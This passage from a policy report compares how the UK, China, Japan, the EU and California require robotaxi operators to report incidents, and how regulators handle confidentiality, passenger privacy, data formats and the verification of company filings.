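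The Act creates three levels of offence. Failing to answer an information notice, or answering it misleadingly, carries up to two years in prison. Withholding safety information or giving false safety information carries up to five years. The maximum rises to 14 years if accurate information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and an incident of that kind then kills or seriously injures someone.

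Under British law, information is relevant to safety if it would change a reasonable observer's view of how safely the vehicle is likely to travel. The information Cruise left out of its written crash report to NHTSA would almost certainly have met that test, because its car had failed to recognize that a person was underneath. Prosecutors would not have to prove that Cruise meant to mislead anyone. To defend itself, Cruise would have to prove that it had taken all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence, which would be difficult because it let a paralegal file the follow-up report without a lawyer's review.

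The 14-year offence probably would not have applied, because the pedestrian was hurt before Cruise reported anything. It could have applied if Cruise had kept the cars running and another car had dragged someone in the same way.

A company can't go to prison, so the Act also makes individuals liable. The government can require each company to nominate a person responsible for the information it provides. If the company commits one of the first two offences, that person is guilty too unless they prove they took all reasonable precautions. A senior manager who consents to the offence or connives in it is also guilty. Personal liability gives someone inside the company a strong reason to check a report before it goes out, which a $1.5 million fine on the company may not.

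Heavy personal penalties could also make people say as little as possible. The Act partly guards against this by generally barring prosecutors from using a person's answers to an official notice against that person, except in trials for offences such as lying or withholding safety information. It also provides for separate inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them, without assigning blame.

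The Act includes a power to require reports from police and local authorities as well as companies. If ministers use it well, the regulator could compare a company's account of a blocked ambulance with the city's records, which no California rule provides for.

In Britain, a company carrying passengers can apply for a permit that replaces the ordinary taxi and bus rules. If the service resembles a taxi, the company needs the consent of the local taxi licensing authority, which can give a British city bargaining power that San Francisco lacks. The permit can include conditions on collecting and sharing data. It must require the holder to publish reports on its service, including what it does for older and disabled passengers and how it keeps passengers safe.

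Most of these provisions still need detailed rules. The Act sets severe penalties for breaking the reporting duty, but it doesn't list the crashes or stoppages a company must report, or set routine deadlines. In 2025 the UK government's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* called for evidence on regulation after launch, sanctions and incident investigation. The government planned to open passenger permits in spring 2026 and bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027. The official text labelled the section on nominated individuals "prospective", meaning it was not in force.

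### China's live feeds

On 30 July 2026 China published GB 44721-2026, its first mandatory national safety standard for level 3 and level 4 driving systems. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, reports in *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* that the standard replaces a recommended one from 2024 and sets a legal minimum for selling such vehicles. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. A Chinese delegate told a UN meeting in January that the country's rules built on the UN draft and added more detailed provisions.

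The standard covers subjects such as safety assurance and remote assistance, according to the technology news site TechNode. A separate mandatory standard, GB 44497-2024, sets requirements for the device that records what an automated vehicle does. Both standards govern the vehicle, but for now the duty to report what happens on the road comes mainly from the rules for tests and demonstrations, which also cover passenger services that run as demonstrations. Baidu's robotaxi service started driverless demonstrations in Wuhan in May 2022, according to *智能汽车风控全景报告* (2025), a survey of legal risks for smart cars by the law firm Zhong Lun.

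National rules from 2021 require a car in a test or demonstration to transmit its identity, control mode, position and movement in real time. It must also save more detailed data, including video, from at least 90 seconds before a crash or failure. The company has 24 hours to report a crash that kills or seriously injures someone. Authorities can suspend its tests or demonstrations if it doesn't.

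Cities apply these national rules and add their own. The Xiamen Municipal Bureau of Industry and Information Technology's 2026 draft, *厦门市智能网联汽车道路测试、示范应用、示范运营实施细则（2026年版）（征求意见稿）*, cites the 2021 rules as its basis and makes the traffic police responsible for handling crashes and compiling traffic-management data. Shenzhen's regulation, in force since August 2022, also requires vehicles to record the 90 seconds before a crash or fault and to keep the data for at least 30 days. California's DMV requires only 30 seconds but makes companies keep the recording for three years. Shenzhen's longer recording gives investigators more evidence of what led to a crash, but the data may already be deleted if they learn of the crash two months later.

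Under the Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology's trial rules for road tests (*北京市自动驾驶车辆道路测试管理实施细则（试行）*), an authorized outside body handled daily supervision, which included processing applications, monitoring the tests and collecting the data. The city has since passed a broader regulation, in force since 1 April 2025, according to China Justice Observer's *Beijing Passes Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2025). Yu, Zhu and Zheng (2025) argue in *Autonomous Vehicles Regulation in Beijing* that conditions were not yet right for a national law, which is one reason cities legislated first.

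A live feed removes much of the delay in California's system. During the San Francisco blackout, an official watching one could have seen hundreds of stopped cars within minutes, while the CPUC waited six weeks for a total. The feed also records events that the company does not think worth reporting.

Position and speed data show that a car has stopped, but not why. It could be unable to handle the situation, waiting at a red light or letting a passenger out. Infrequent readings can also miss short events. The dragging in the Cruise crash could have taken as little as two seconds. One reading per second would probably have shown the movement, but one every 30 seconds could have missed it.

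Chinese authorities are also developing a source of data the companies don't control. In November 2026 the industry ministry published recommended standards for roadside computing devices and for processing roadside traffic data, according to Newly Possible's *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*. A roadside camera could show whether a stopped car was blocking an ambulance. The public gains little from any of this because China publishes no national file of individual crashes comparable to NHTSA's.

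### Japan's police permits

Japan has allowed driverless services since April 2023. Under its Road Traffic Act, an operator needs a permit from the prefecture's public safety commission, which oversees the local police, and must appoint a supervisor to watch over the vehicles. After a crash, the operator's staff must alert the fire service if anyone needs help, send someone to the scene and report to the police immediately. The commission can demand further reports and can suspend or cancel the permit.

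### What prior approval adds to a report

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) notes that NHTSA's crash reports are useful for spotting incidents but cannot by themselves show which system is safer. Type approval also makes it possible to use reports to check a company's cars against the company's own claims. If a safety case claims that the car always yields to ambulances, two blocked ambulances are enough to raise a serious question about that claim, even without knowing how often human drivers block ambulances.

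Approval also changes who has the burden of proof. In the European system, the manufacturer has to show every year that its cars still perform as they did in the assessment. In the United States, NHTSA has to find a pattern in the crash reports, open an investigation and build a case that the system is defective, which takes a long time.

The advantage depends on how much the manufacturer commits to in its safety case. The UN text requires, for example, that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", but Sidley points out that it sets no numerical performance limits, so the manufacturer chooses many of the figures in its safety case. A manufacturer that commits to little will have less to explain later, unless the authority insists on claims that the reports could disprove.

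The legal standards are also hard to measure. British law aims for safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent" human drivers, and the EU uses a similar comparison. Nobody can calculate a crash rate for such drivers, so regulators will have to rely partly on judgments of driving quality. In one method, expert assessors ride along with human drivers and rate them to establish what competent driving looks like.

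Approval also does not reduce the mileage needed to test claims about rare events. If a European manufacturer ran 1,500 robotaxis and each drove 50,000 miles a year, the fleet would cover 75 million miles annually. With the human crash rates in Waymo's American cities as the benchmark, the fleet would need about ten weeks without a serious injury to support a claim about serious injuries, and nearly two years without a fatal crash to support one about fatal crashes.

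The American approach has produced far more public evidence. The insurance institute's study of Waymo was possible because NHTSA publishes its crash reports and Waymo publishes its mileage. If European authorities don't publish the manufacturers' reports, outside researchers won't be able to repeat that work, and the public will have to trust the authorities that approved the cars, who may be reluctant to conclude that they made a mistake.

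California could combine the two approaches. The DMV now requires a safety case from companies applying for permits, and it receives regular reports on their vehicles. It could ask each company to explain any reported result that contradicts its safety case, without waiting for Congress to create a federal approval system. The DMV would need to publish enough of the claims and results for outsiders to follow the comparison.

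The table compares the rules as of early December 2026.

| | Who reports | Which events | How fast | To whom | Published | If a report is false or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185, in force from late January 2027 at the earliest | Manufacturer | Critical and significant occurrences | Early notice of the most serious, then periodic reports | Approval authority | Depends on national rules | Depends on national rules |
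| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Manufacturer | Critical collisions, other safety problems, yearly performance | Without delay, one month, or yearly | Approval authorities; the Commission also receives urgent reports | No routine public file | National penalties, possible loss of approval |
| Germany, in addition to EU rules | Vehicle's keeper | Crashes, near misses, remote interventions, swerves, disruptions | Stored at the time, handed over on request | Federal Motor Transport Authority | No routine public file | Possible loss of the operating permit |
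| United Kingdom, not fully in force | Self-driving entity and licensed operator | Regulations still to specify | Regulations or individual notices | Transport secretary | Permit holders must publish reports on their service | Up to 2, 5 or 14 years in prison |
| China, tests and demonstrations | Company running the vehicles | Live position and movement, serious crashes | Live, or 24 hours for serious crashes | City and provincial authorities | No national crash file | Suspension of tests or service |
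| Japan | Service operator | Crashes, and anything the commission asks about | Immediately after a crash | Police and public safety commission | No routine public file | Suspension or loss of the permit |

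## Who may see the data, and what may be kept secret?

Most of the authorities compared above do not routinely publish what driverless services report to them. More of the American record is public, but companies can ask agencies to withhold parts of it, usually arguing that release would expose trade secrets, invade passengers' privacy, or both. A company can choose to disclose its own trade secrets, but the privacy interest belongs to the passengers.

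Many data fields raise only a privacy concern or only a trade-secrecy concern. The route of an empty robotaxi reveals nothing about any passenger, so a company that wants to hide it must rely on trade secrecy. The address where a passenger got out is a privacy matter even if it has no value to competitors. San Francisco's taxi workers' alliance told the CPUC that robotaxi fleet details such as licence plates could be public because the records contain no driver's name, licence number or pay.

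### The legal tests

In California, a trade secret is information that has economic value because others don't know it and that its owner has made reasonable efforts to protect. According to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Resolving Pending Transportation Network Company Claims of Confidentiality* (2025), a company must prove every part of that definition. Even then, the commission weighs the public's interest in the data against the company's interest in secrecy and may order release.

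California courts assess privacy claims by asking whether the law protects the interest at stake, whether the person could reasonably expect privacy in the circumstances, and whether the invasion is serious. If all three are true, the government needs a stronger reason for disclosure the more sensitive the information is. Disclosing names and contact details requires a legitimate and important reason, while disclosing medical details requires a compelling one. The commission put trip data in the less sensitive group, although a drop-off outside a cancer clinic is close to a medical detail.

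Federal law makes commercial secrecy easier to claim. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that a federal agency can withhold commercial information if the owner customarily keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The owner does not have to show that release would cause substantial competitive harm.

### How companies claim confidentiality

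NHTSA's crash form lets a company claim confidentiality for the narrative, the software version and whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain (ODD). The company has to justify the claim, and NHTSA's chief counsel decides whether to accept it. The vehicle safety law also allows NHTSA to publish confidential information if it decides that safety requires it.

General Order 66-D has governed confidentiality claims at the California Public Utilities Commission since January 2018. A company must identify the specific information it wants kept confidential, cite the law that protects it, and support the facts with a declaration under penalty of perjury. The commission gave no weight to one Lyft declaration on privacy, partly because it described only what third parties "may" do with the data and was not based on personal knowledge.

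By November 2024, Waymo and Cruise had claimed confidentiality for some of their data on trips, incidents, complaints and charging. No company had claimed confidentiality for its reports on the free pilot services, so the CPUC published those in full.

### Tesla's crash narratives

For most of a year, Tesla was the only automated-vehicle operator that redacted every crash narrative it sent to NHTSA. In May 2026 it released all 17, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*. Most of the crashes were not the driving system's fault, so the redactions had probably made Tesla's record look worse than it was.

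But the narratives also showed that a remote worker was driving the car in at least two of the crashes, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. No other field on the form would have shown this clearly. In one crash, the safety monitor asked for help, and the remote worker took over, sped up, and drove over a kerb into a metal fence. A regulator who read this would look at remote driving, while an outsider who saw only a redacted report would have blamed the software.

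The change seems to have lasted. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces a readable narrative from September 2026, in which a robotaxi in Dallas hit a pothole at about 29 mph and a rider reported seeking medical care.

Tesla has not extended this openness to its driver-assistance systems. In October 2025, two Teslas stopped in live freeway lanes, one in Florida and one in Arizona, and other vehicles hit them. Both drivers died. Tesla reported that driver assistance was engaged and the cars were stationary, but it redacted the narrative, software version and operating area (Popa, 2026, *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*). Outsiders therefore can't tell why the cars stopped. Journalists have been matching such reports to news stories one by one for Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and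 FSD crashes hidden in its data*.

In June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA why it allows this, arguing that the agency can reject Tesla's claims but does not use that power (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). They inferred this from the redactions, which don't show whether the chief counsel approved each claim or never ruled on it. NHTSA could settle the point by publishing its rulings. Tesla has also weakened its own case by releasing 17 crash accounts, which makes it hard to argue that such accounts are inherently trade secrets.

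The same problem now affects the Cybercab, which Tesla built for driverless service. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that NHTSA asked Tesla 21 questions about the vehicle and that the public version of the answers contains no information.

### The dispute over Uber's and Lyft's trips

California has examined secrecy claims most fully in ride-hailing. According to the San Francisco Public Press, when the CPUC began regulating ride-hailing companies in 2013, it let them file their annual reports confidentially because it accepted that publication could put "nascent" firms at an unfair disadvantage. In March 2020 the commission reversed this policy and decided to presume reports public unless a company could justify secrecy.

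The companies then contested the reports almost year by year. The commission denied Lyft's appeal over the 2020 reports in May 2022, then suspended that ruling a month later while Lyft sought a rehearing, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Appendix A*. The commission ruled on the reports for 2014 to 2019 in December 2023, and on those for 2021 to 2024 in August 2025.

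The California Public Utilities Commission agreed with the companies' trade-secret argument that the data were secret and valuable, but concluded that the public interest in traffic, safety and equal access outweighed the companies' interest. Lyft had shown that it restricted access to its trip data, required new employees to sign confidentiality agreements, and had spent heavily on collecting the data. As evidence of the data's value, it pointed to businesses that sell similar information and quoted San Francisco's transport agency, which had said that access would save it hundreds of hours of staff time.

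Washington's Supreme Court reached a similar position in *Lyft v. City of Seattle* (2018). The court called the question close but accepted that ride counts by zip code were trade secrets. It still sent the case back because the companies also had to show that disclosure was clearly against the public interest.

Lyft hired two academics, Jan Whittington and Feiyang Sun, to test whether outsiders could re-identify passengers from trip data. They treated a unique trip as an identifiable one. Nearly every trip was unique when the data included pickup and drop-off census blocks and times to the second. For trips from 2015 to 2017, 64% were still unique when the data included only zip codes and times to the nearest 15 minutes.

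The commission replied, correctly, that a unique record does not by itself name anyone. It also said that nobody had reported a privacy breach in Chicago, which publishes ride-hailing trips with times rounded to 15 minutes. This evidence is weaker than the commission made it sound, because someone who looks up a former partner's trip has no reason to report it. California would round times to 30 minutes to be safer, but Chicago also hides the census tract when very few trips share the same tract and time. Uber had proposed a similar safeguard, requiring at least 11 matching trips, but the commission chose not to adopt it.

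The commission ordered Uber, Lyft and two smaller companies to publish these fields, among others:

- miles driven in each of the three periods
- the total fare, which robotaxi reports omit
- the vehicle's make, model and year
- request, pickup and drop-off times, rounded to the nearest half hour
- pickup and drop-off locations by zip code, census tract and census block

Companies may redact coordinates, ride numbers, and drivers' identities and pay. They can no longer claim confidentiality for the same fields every year, only for new categories that the commission has not yet considered.

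Publishing census blocks is hard to reconcile with the commission's reasoning that nobody could tell from a zip code whether a passenger had visited a sensitive place. A block is much smaller, often bounded by four streets, and Lyft pointed out that some have as few as five residents.

### How a trip record can identify a passenger

Re-identification means working out who a record describes when it contains no name. In 2013, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied 15 months of mobile phone records for 1.5 million people and found that four points, each a time and a place, were enough to single out 95% of them. Uber cited this result against the CPUC, but it applies best to data that link many journeys by the same person. California's ride-hailing files contain no number identifying the passenger, so each record gives only two points, a pickup and a drop-off.

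A trip's start and end points can be enough to expose a passenger if somebody already knows one of them. An analyst once used New York taxi records with exact coordinates to identify customers of a strip club by looking up where their rides ended. With similar records, a jealous partner or an employer who saw someone get into a robotaxi could look up where that person went.

Suppose a passenger requests a robotaxi at 2:04 p.m., gets in at 2:11, rides three miles and gets out at home at 2:29. The table shows what happens as the agency makes the record less detailed.

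| Version of the record | Pickup and drop-off | What an observer of the pickup could learn | What analysts lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates, to the second | 2:11 and 2:29 | The passenger's home address | Nothing |
| Census block, to 15 minutes | 2:15 and 2:30 | The block, sometimes only a few homes | Where along the kerb the car stopped |
| Census tract, to 30 minutes | 2:00 and 2:30 | A neighbourhood of about 4,000 people | Likely streets, and the time this ride took |
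| Zip code, to 30 minutes | 2:00 and 2:30 | Usually little, because several trips match | Service gaps between neighbourhoods |
| Monthly total | None | Nothing | Any pattern by place or hour |

The observer's chance of success depends on how many other trips look the same. San Francisco had about 13,000 robotaxi trips a day in December 2024 and has about 240 census tracts. If those trips were spread evenly over the tracts and the 48 half-hours in a day, an average of 1.1 other trips would share the passenger's pickup tract and half-hour. About 32% of the time there would be no other trip, and the observer would know which tract the passenger went to. If the data used the city's 32 zip codes instead of tracts, there would be about 8.5 other trips on average, and almost always at least one. Real trips cluster, so the risk is lower downtown at 6 p.m. and higher in a quiet district at 3 a.m.

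Rounding also distorts the measures that regulators need most. The passenger waited seven minutes, but the request and the pickup both round to 2:00, so the published wait is zero. The ride took 18 minutes at an average of 10 mph, but the published times make it look like 30 minutes at 6 mph.

Rounding times to the half hour distorts average waits less than individual ones. A seven-minute wait appears as 30 minutes about 7 times in 30, when it crosses a rounding boundary, and as zero otherwise. Over many trips the average is still seven minutes, but an analyst can't recover the longest tenth of waits. The CPUC could fix this by calculating each wait from the unrounded times and publishing it in a band, such as 5 to 10 minutes.

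Coarse areas also make trip data less useful. At least 19 Bay Area zip codes cross county lines, so they can't give exact county totals, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (2025). San Francisco's largest zip code covers nearly five square miles, which is too big to show which roads the cars used. The authority therefore wanted data by census block. A better compromise would be to publish data by census tract, withhold figures for tracts with too few trips, and give block-level data only to agencies that model traffic.

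### What the Constitution limits

The Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches, restricts how governments obtain business records. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a city rule that made hotels show their guest registers to any police officer on demand. A hotel owner who refused could be arrested on the spot. The court held that the owner must first have a chance to ask a neutral decision-maker to review the demand. It did not object to the rule that hotels keep the registers.

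A federal judge relied on *Patel* in 2019 to block a New York law that required Airbnb to hand over data on its hosts every month. Lyft cited both cases against the CPUC, which found them irrelevant because other laws determine whether an agency can publish records it already holds. Quarterly robotaxi reporting also looks easier to defend in court than the hotel rule in *Patel*, since companies can contest the requirements before they take effect. A demand for live access to vehicle data, with immediate penalties and no chance to object, would be easier to challenge.

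Passengers have their own rights, but the ruling in *Sanchez v. Los Angeles Department of Transportation* (2022) did little to protect them. Los Angeles required scooter companies to send it the location of each scooter through the Mobility Data Specification, a common data format. Justin Sanchez, a rider, argued that the city could work out who had taken each trip. The federal appeals court for the western states held that collecting the data was not a search, because riders had voluntarily given their locations to the companies.

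The court distinguished *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), in which the Supreme Court required a warrant for a week or more of a person's mobile phone location records. People carry their phones almost everywhere, while a scooter record covers one trip and doesn't name the rider. If a city demanded robotaxi records with a passenger number that linked months of rides, the demand would be more like the one in *Carpenter*. Leaving that number out therefore protects passengers' privacy and reduces the agency's legal risk.

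Lyft also argued that publication would take its property without compensation. The Supreme Court's main precedent, *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), protects companies that gave the government trade secrets under an explicit promise of confidentiality. The California Public Utilities Commission rejected Lyft's claim because the company had no reasonable expectation that its reports would stay secret. Regulators should therefore be careful about promising secrecy to get data quickly.

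### What remains undecided for robotaxis

San Francisco asked the CPUC to settle in advance which robotaxi data would be public. Cruise and Zoox replied that General Order 66-D, the commission's existing procedure for confidentiality claims, was enough. In its November 2024 decision, the commission kept that procedure and did not rule on the companies' confidentiality claims. It said it would wait for a complete claim covering all the required data, including the new reports on citations, collisions and stoppages.

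The August 2025 ride-hailing decision also left the question unsettled, because the commission closed that case and moved the remaining issues about autonomous vehicles to a new one. Waymo still redacted the number of trips in each census tract from its filing for the third quarter of 2026, so the dispute appears to be open.

The ride-hailing decision gives the commission a strong starting point, since ride-hailing and driverless trip records have many fields in common. Waymo could argue that its position is different because it provides nearly all the driverless rides in California, so even an industry total would reveal its business. But the commission ordered publication in the ride-hailing case even though the trade-secret findings were based on the assumption that this would expose valuable information about individual companies.

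### The Dutch review of Tesla's software

In April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised). RDW first said the system was safer than other driver-assistance systems, then said in June that it was at least as safe. It has not published evidence for either statement or explained how it measured safety, according to Reuters' *Pressured by Tesla, European regulators keep 'Full Self-Driving' safety data secret*. Regulators in six other European countries told Reuters they could not release data on the system's tests or performance.

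Emails obtained by Reuters show that Tesla had pressed for secrecy since late 2024. In April 2025, one employee wanted confirmation that RDW would "never" release a certain document, and said Tesla could not provide more information until this was clear. RDW says it makes its own decisions about trade secrets and has not withheld anything at Tesla's request. *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla also pushed RDW to scale back its review and objected to a €365,000 bill. Without the test results, outsiders can't judge whether that pressure made any difference.

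RDW has a reasonable case for protecting details of how the software works. The case is much weaker for pass rates and test descriptions, which seem unlikely to help a competitor. Oliver Carsten, a transport-safety professor who has helped write European rules on automated driving, told Reuters he saw no reason to keep such details secret.

The case matters for driverless services because Europe's approval authorities will also hold those services' safety cases and yearly performance reports, and may treat them as trade secrets. When the data is secret, the company can also choose which figures people see. Norway's road authority told Reuters that the data it received from the Dutch differed from the statistics on Tesla's website, and it told drivers that the website made the cars look safer.

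In September, Tesla announced that cars using the system had been in 12 collisions in five European countries, compared with 627 involving manually driven vehicles, Reuters reports. Without mileage for each group, readers can't tell from those counts which is safer.

### Ways to share the data

Agencies can give different people different versions of the same data, an approach called tiered access. The CPUC could keep exact coordinates for investigations, give cities data by census block for planning, and publish data by census tract. California's public-records law lets an agency share exempt records with another agency that agrees to keep them confidential, without then having to release them to everyone. The *Privacy Principles for Mobility Data*, whose contributors included people from Uber, Lyft and San Francisco's transport agency, warn public bodies that hold trip data to prepare for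 records requests. A city should therefore sign a confidentiality agreement before it receives the data.

Aggregation protects passengers well when a service is large, but it can hide most of a small service's data. Nomad Transit, one of the smaller companies in the ride-hailing case, found that 41% of its trips over two months in 2022 were the only trip to leave their census tract that day. If the CPUC hid every tract with fewer than 11 trips, little would be left to analyse. Grouping a new robotaxi company's trips by larger areas or longer periods would work better.

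Delaying the release of data protects trade secrets better than it protects privacy. Last year's pickup patterns are less useful to a competitor than last week's, but a record of someone's visit to an abortion clinic can remain sensitive for decades. Agencies should delay the release of commercially sensitive totals, but should not use delay as a substitute for removing personal detail.

Researchers who need exact records can work on a secure system controlled by the agency. Before any results leave the system, the agency checks that they identify nobody. The ride-hailing case suggests this is practical, since Lyft gave Whittington and Sun confidential access to nine years of its reports. But Lyft chose those researchers to support its own legal argument. A regulator should choose the researchers instead, and let them publish findings that the company dislikes.

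All of these arrangements work better with an agreed list of which fields are public, which are confidential and which depend on the circumstances, settled in advance. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority asked for such a list in the ride-hailing case. Without one, a company gains from making even a weak confidentiality claim, because the data stay hidden while the agency considers it. The CPUC did not finish ruling on the 2021 reports until August 2025.

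### The fear of misreading

The industry warns that the public will misread data about routine driving. That concern is reasonable, since disengagement counts looked like safety scores. The CPUC replied that when it decides what to publish, it could choose a format that reduces confusion.

Keeping data secret doesn't prevent it from being misread. According to the Office of Senator Markey, Tesla's public safety claims rested on a comparison between Tesla crashes in which an airbag deployed and federal data on crashes in which a vehicle was towed. The federal figure includes many milder crashes, so the comparison exaggerated Tesla's advantage. Outsiders could spot the mismatch because the federal data and definitions were public, but they could not calculate the right figure without Tesla's records.

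Regulators can reduce confusion by publishing mileage and definitions next to every count, and by marking the date of any change to a definition. They could also let companies attach short explanations to their figures. If Waymo thinks a two-minute stop at a dark traffic signal was harmless, it could say so beside the record, and readers could compare that explanation with how long the car stood there and what it blocked.

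## What must an agency be able to do itself?

To publish clear figures or act on bad ones, an agency needs staff who can turn a company's files into data they trust. Waymo's report to the CPUC for the third quarter of 2026 was due on 1 November, but the agency's work on such a filing starts before it arrives and continues after the deadline.

### One filing, step by step

| Step | Skills needed | What goes wrong without them |
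|---|---|---|
| Writing the template and data dictionary | Knowledge of databases and of how robotaxis operate | Companies count different things under the same name |
| Receiving the files | Data engineering and security | Files go missing or confidential records leak |
| Automatic checks | Programming | Errors reach the analysis |
| Correction | Record-keeping, and the authority to reject a file | Nobody knows which version a decision relied on |
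| Linking to other records | Data matching | One event looks like three, or a pattern stays hidden |
| Analysis | Statistics and traffic engineering | Staff mistake chance or a changed definition for a trend |
| Decision | Law and policy | The agency finds a problem and does nothing |
| Publication | Privacy protection and clear writing | Passengers become identifiable, or readers misunderstand the figures |

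CPUC staff write the template, which is a set of blank tables, and the data dictionary, which defines each field. The dictionary must specify even the time zone. The San Francisco blackout overwhelmed Waymo's remote workers at about 5 p.m. on 20 December 2025, which was 1 a.m. on 21 December in the universal time that many computer systems use. If one company filed in local time and another in universal time, an analyst would put the same evening's events on different days.

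Companies also need time to build the systems that fill in the template. Waymo and Zoox asked for at least 180 days, and companies warned that compiling data by hand would cause errors. The commission gave them less than two months, though it simplified the first quarter's reports. Automatic checks matter most for rushed filings like those. A simple program could flag:

- a stop that ends before it begins
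- a vehicle identification number that fails its built-in check digit
- coordinates that lie outside the census tract named in the same row
- fleet totals with fewer manual removals than the individual reports for the same months
- a sudden change in an average, such as the jump in Waymo's passengers per ride in April 2026

A jump in an average may be real or an error, so someone at the agency has to ask the company about it. If the company sends a corrected file, the agency should keep both versions and note what changed. Otherwise, nobody can later tell whether a permit decision relied on the wrong figures.

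Linking records is easier when they share an identifier. At the request of San Francisco's transport agency, the commission required companies to report each citation's number, which lets staff find the matching police record. The commission declined to require a trip number for each incident. Staff can often find the trip anyway, because the trip and incident files both contain the vehicle's identification number and the time. This is less reliable than a shared number because a clock error of a few minutes could lead staff to match a stoppage to the wrong passenger's trip.

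Suppose the linked files show that robotaxis keep getting stuck beside one fire station. An analyst can ask the company for more data, but only a manager or commissioner can order a change, and the DMV may be the agency with that power. The analyst therefore needs to know whom to tell and what evidence that person will require.

### The Mobility Data Specification

A common format saves each agency from writing its own template and each company from filling in a different one for every city. Los Angeles created the Mobility Data Specification (MDS) in 2018 to manage shared scooters. The Open Mobility Foundation, a non-profit led by cities, now maintains it. Version 2.0, released in 2023, added a mode for passenger services, including taxis, ride-hailing and robotaxis.

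In this mode, a company's computers send the city a message when a vehicle's status changes, for example from available to reserved or from reserved to carrying a passenger. They can also send the vehicle's location, the route and times of each trip, the fare and whether the passenger needed a wheelchair-accessible vehicle. The CPUC's robotaxi reports don't include the fare, so a city using the MDS would have fare data that the state lacks.

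The specification also lets a city publish rules, such as the boundary of a closed area, in a form that a company's software can read. This could help companies meet the California DMV's requirement to direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes. A separate format, the Work Zone Data Exchange, lets road agencies publish where construction is under way.

There appears to be no well-documented case of a city requiring an MDS feed from a robotaxi fleet. Cities in California and Texas have no permit they could attach the requirement to. MDS also wasn't designed around the CPUC's test for a stoppage, which depends on whether the car needed outside help. An agency that adopted MDS would have to add fields for outside help, software versions, and the outcome of remote assistance.

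### Quarterly, monthly or live?

How often operators should report depends on how quickly the agency can act. The table uses the CPUC's quarterly deadlines and its staff's 2023 proposal for monthly reports due on the tenth of the following month.

| Frequency | Age of an event when the report is due | Suitable uses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | 31 to 123 days | Planning, permit reviews, long-term trends | Problems can continue for months |
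| Monthly | 10 to 40 days | Spotting a bad software update or a new trouble spot | More frequent checking by companies and staff |
| Live | Seconds or minutes | Managing traffic and emergencies | Computing, round-the-clock staff and privacy protection |

The companies told the CPUC that they should not have to report more than once a quarter. Cruise said monthly reports would require it to hire more people and take existing staff away from improving the service. Waymo called monthly reporting impractical, and live reporting even more so. The companies also questioned why the commission wanted the data so often and whether its staff could take in and analyse it.

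The CPUC kept the quarterly schedule, calling it a reasonable balance, and noted that staff could ask for urgent data at any time. It also let staff request copies of monthly reports if another agency adopted them. The DMV has since adopted monthly reports for system failures during testing, but they don't cover the commercial robotaxis that concern the CPUC most.

NHTSA collects its less urgent crash reports monthly because companies can change a vehicle's software remotely, and an undetected defect could have serious consequences. This is also a good reason to collect stoppage reports monthly. A quarterly file can cover several software versions, and the company may have replaced all of them before an analyst opens it.

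Live data takes much more work to handle. If 1,000 cars each sent their position every five seconds, the agency would receive about 17 million records a day. Someone would also have to watch the feed at night and know whom to call. An alert would take less work and wouldn't give anyone a record of passengers' trips. For example, the rules could require a company to notify the city and state whenever more than 20 of its cars had been stuck for two minutes within the same hour. During the blackout, Waymo averaged about 145 stops of that length per hour, so the alert would have gone out early.

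### Checking what a company leaves out

An agency needs records from someone other than the company to find events that the company never entered. Automatic checks can find impossible entries, but only in the data the company submits. In 2015, the US transport department's inspector general recommended that NHTSA do more to verify what manufacturers submit, according to National Law Review.

Police reports are useful for serious crashes but include few minor ones. Emergency-call logs can show that an ambulance was blocked or a dispatcher was left on hold. An insurance claim with no matching crash report may mean a crash went unreported, although claims can arrive months later. Video can show whether a car that the company described as clear of traffic was blocking a bus. When CPUC staff proposed new reporting rules in 2023, the commission asked the parties whether they wanted to share municipal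 data with it. That would be the easiest way for the commission to get the emergency and transit logs.

Two incomplete lists can also show roughly how many events both of them missed. Suppose that over three months a company reports 120 stops that blocked a bus or an emergency vehicle. The city's own logs contain 80, and 50 of those match stops on the company's list. The company therefore caught 50 of the city's 80 events, or 62.5%. If it caught the same share of all events, the total was:

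120 × 80 / 50 = 192

The two lists together contain 150 different events, and an estimated 42 or so more are on neither list. The 95% range for the total is roughly 167 to 215, so the number missing from both lists could be as low as 17 or as high as 65.

This method, called capture-recapture, assumes that being on one list doesn't make an event more likely to be on the other. That is often false here, because a car blocking a busy street at noon is easy for both the company and the city to notice. The estimate of 192 would then be too low. Analysts can reduce this error by estimating busy and quiet places separately.

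Matching errors can instead make the estimate too high. If staff failed to recognize 10 of the 50 matches because the recorded times differed, they would calculate a total of 240 and wrongly conclude that the company had caught only half of the city's events. An agency should therefore check the unmatched records before accusing a company of hiding anything.

Inspectors can also check the filing against the company's own records. They might draw 300 long stops at random from the vehicles' raw logs and look for each one in the filing. If all 300 were there, they could be 95% confident that the company had left out fewer than about 1% of the long stops in its logs. The inspectors should draw the sample themselves, since a company that chooses it can avoid its worst days. They can also check reported mileage by reading the odometers of randomly chosen cars.

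### NHTSA after the 2025 cuts

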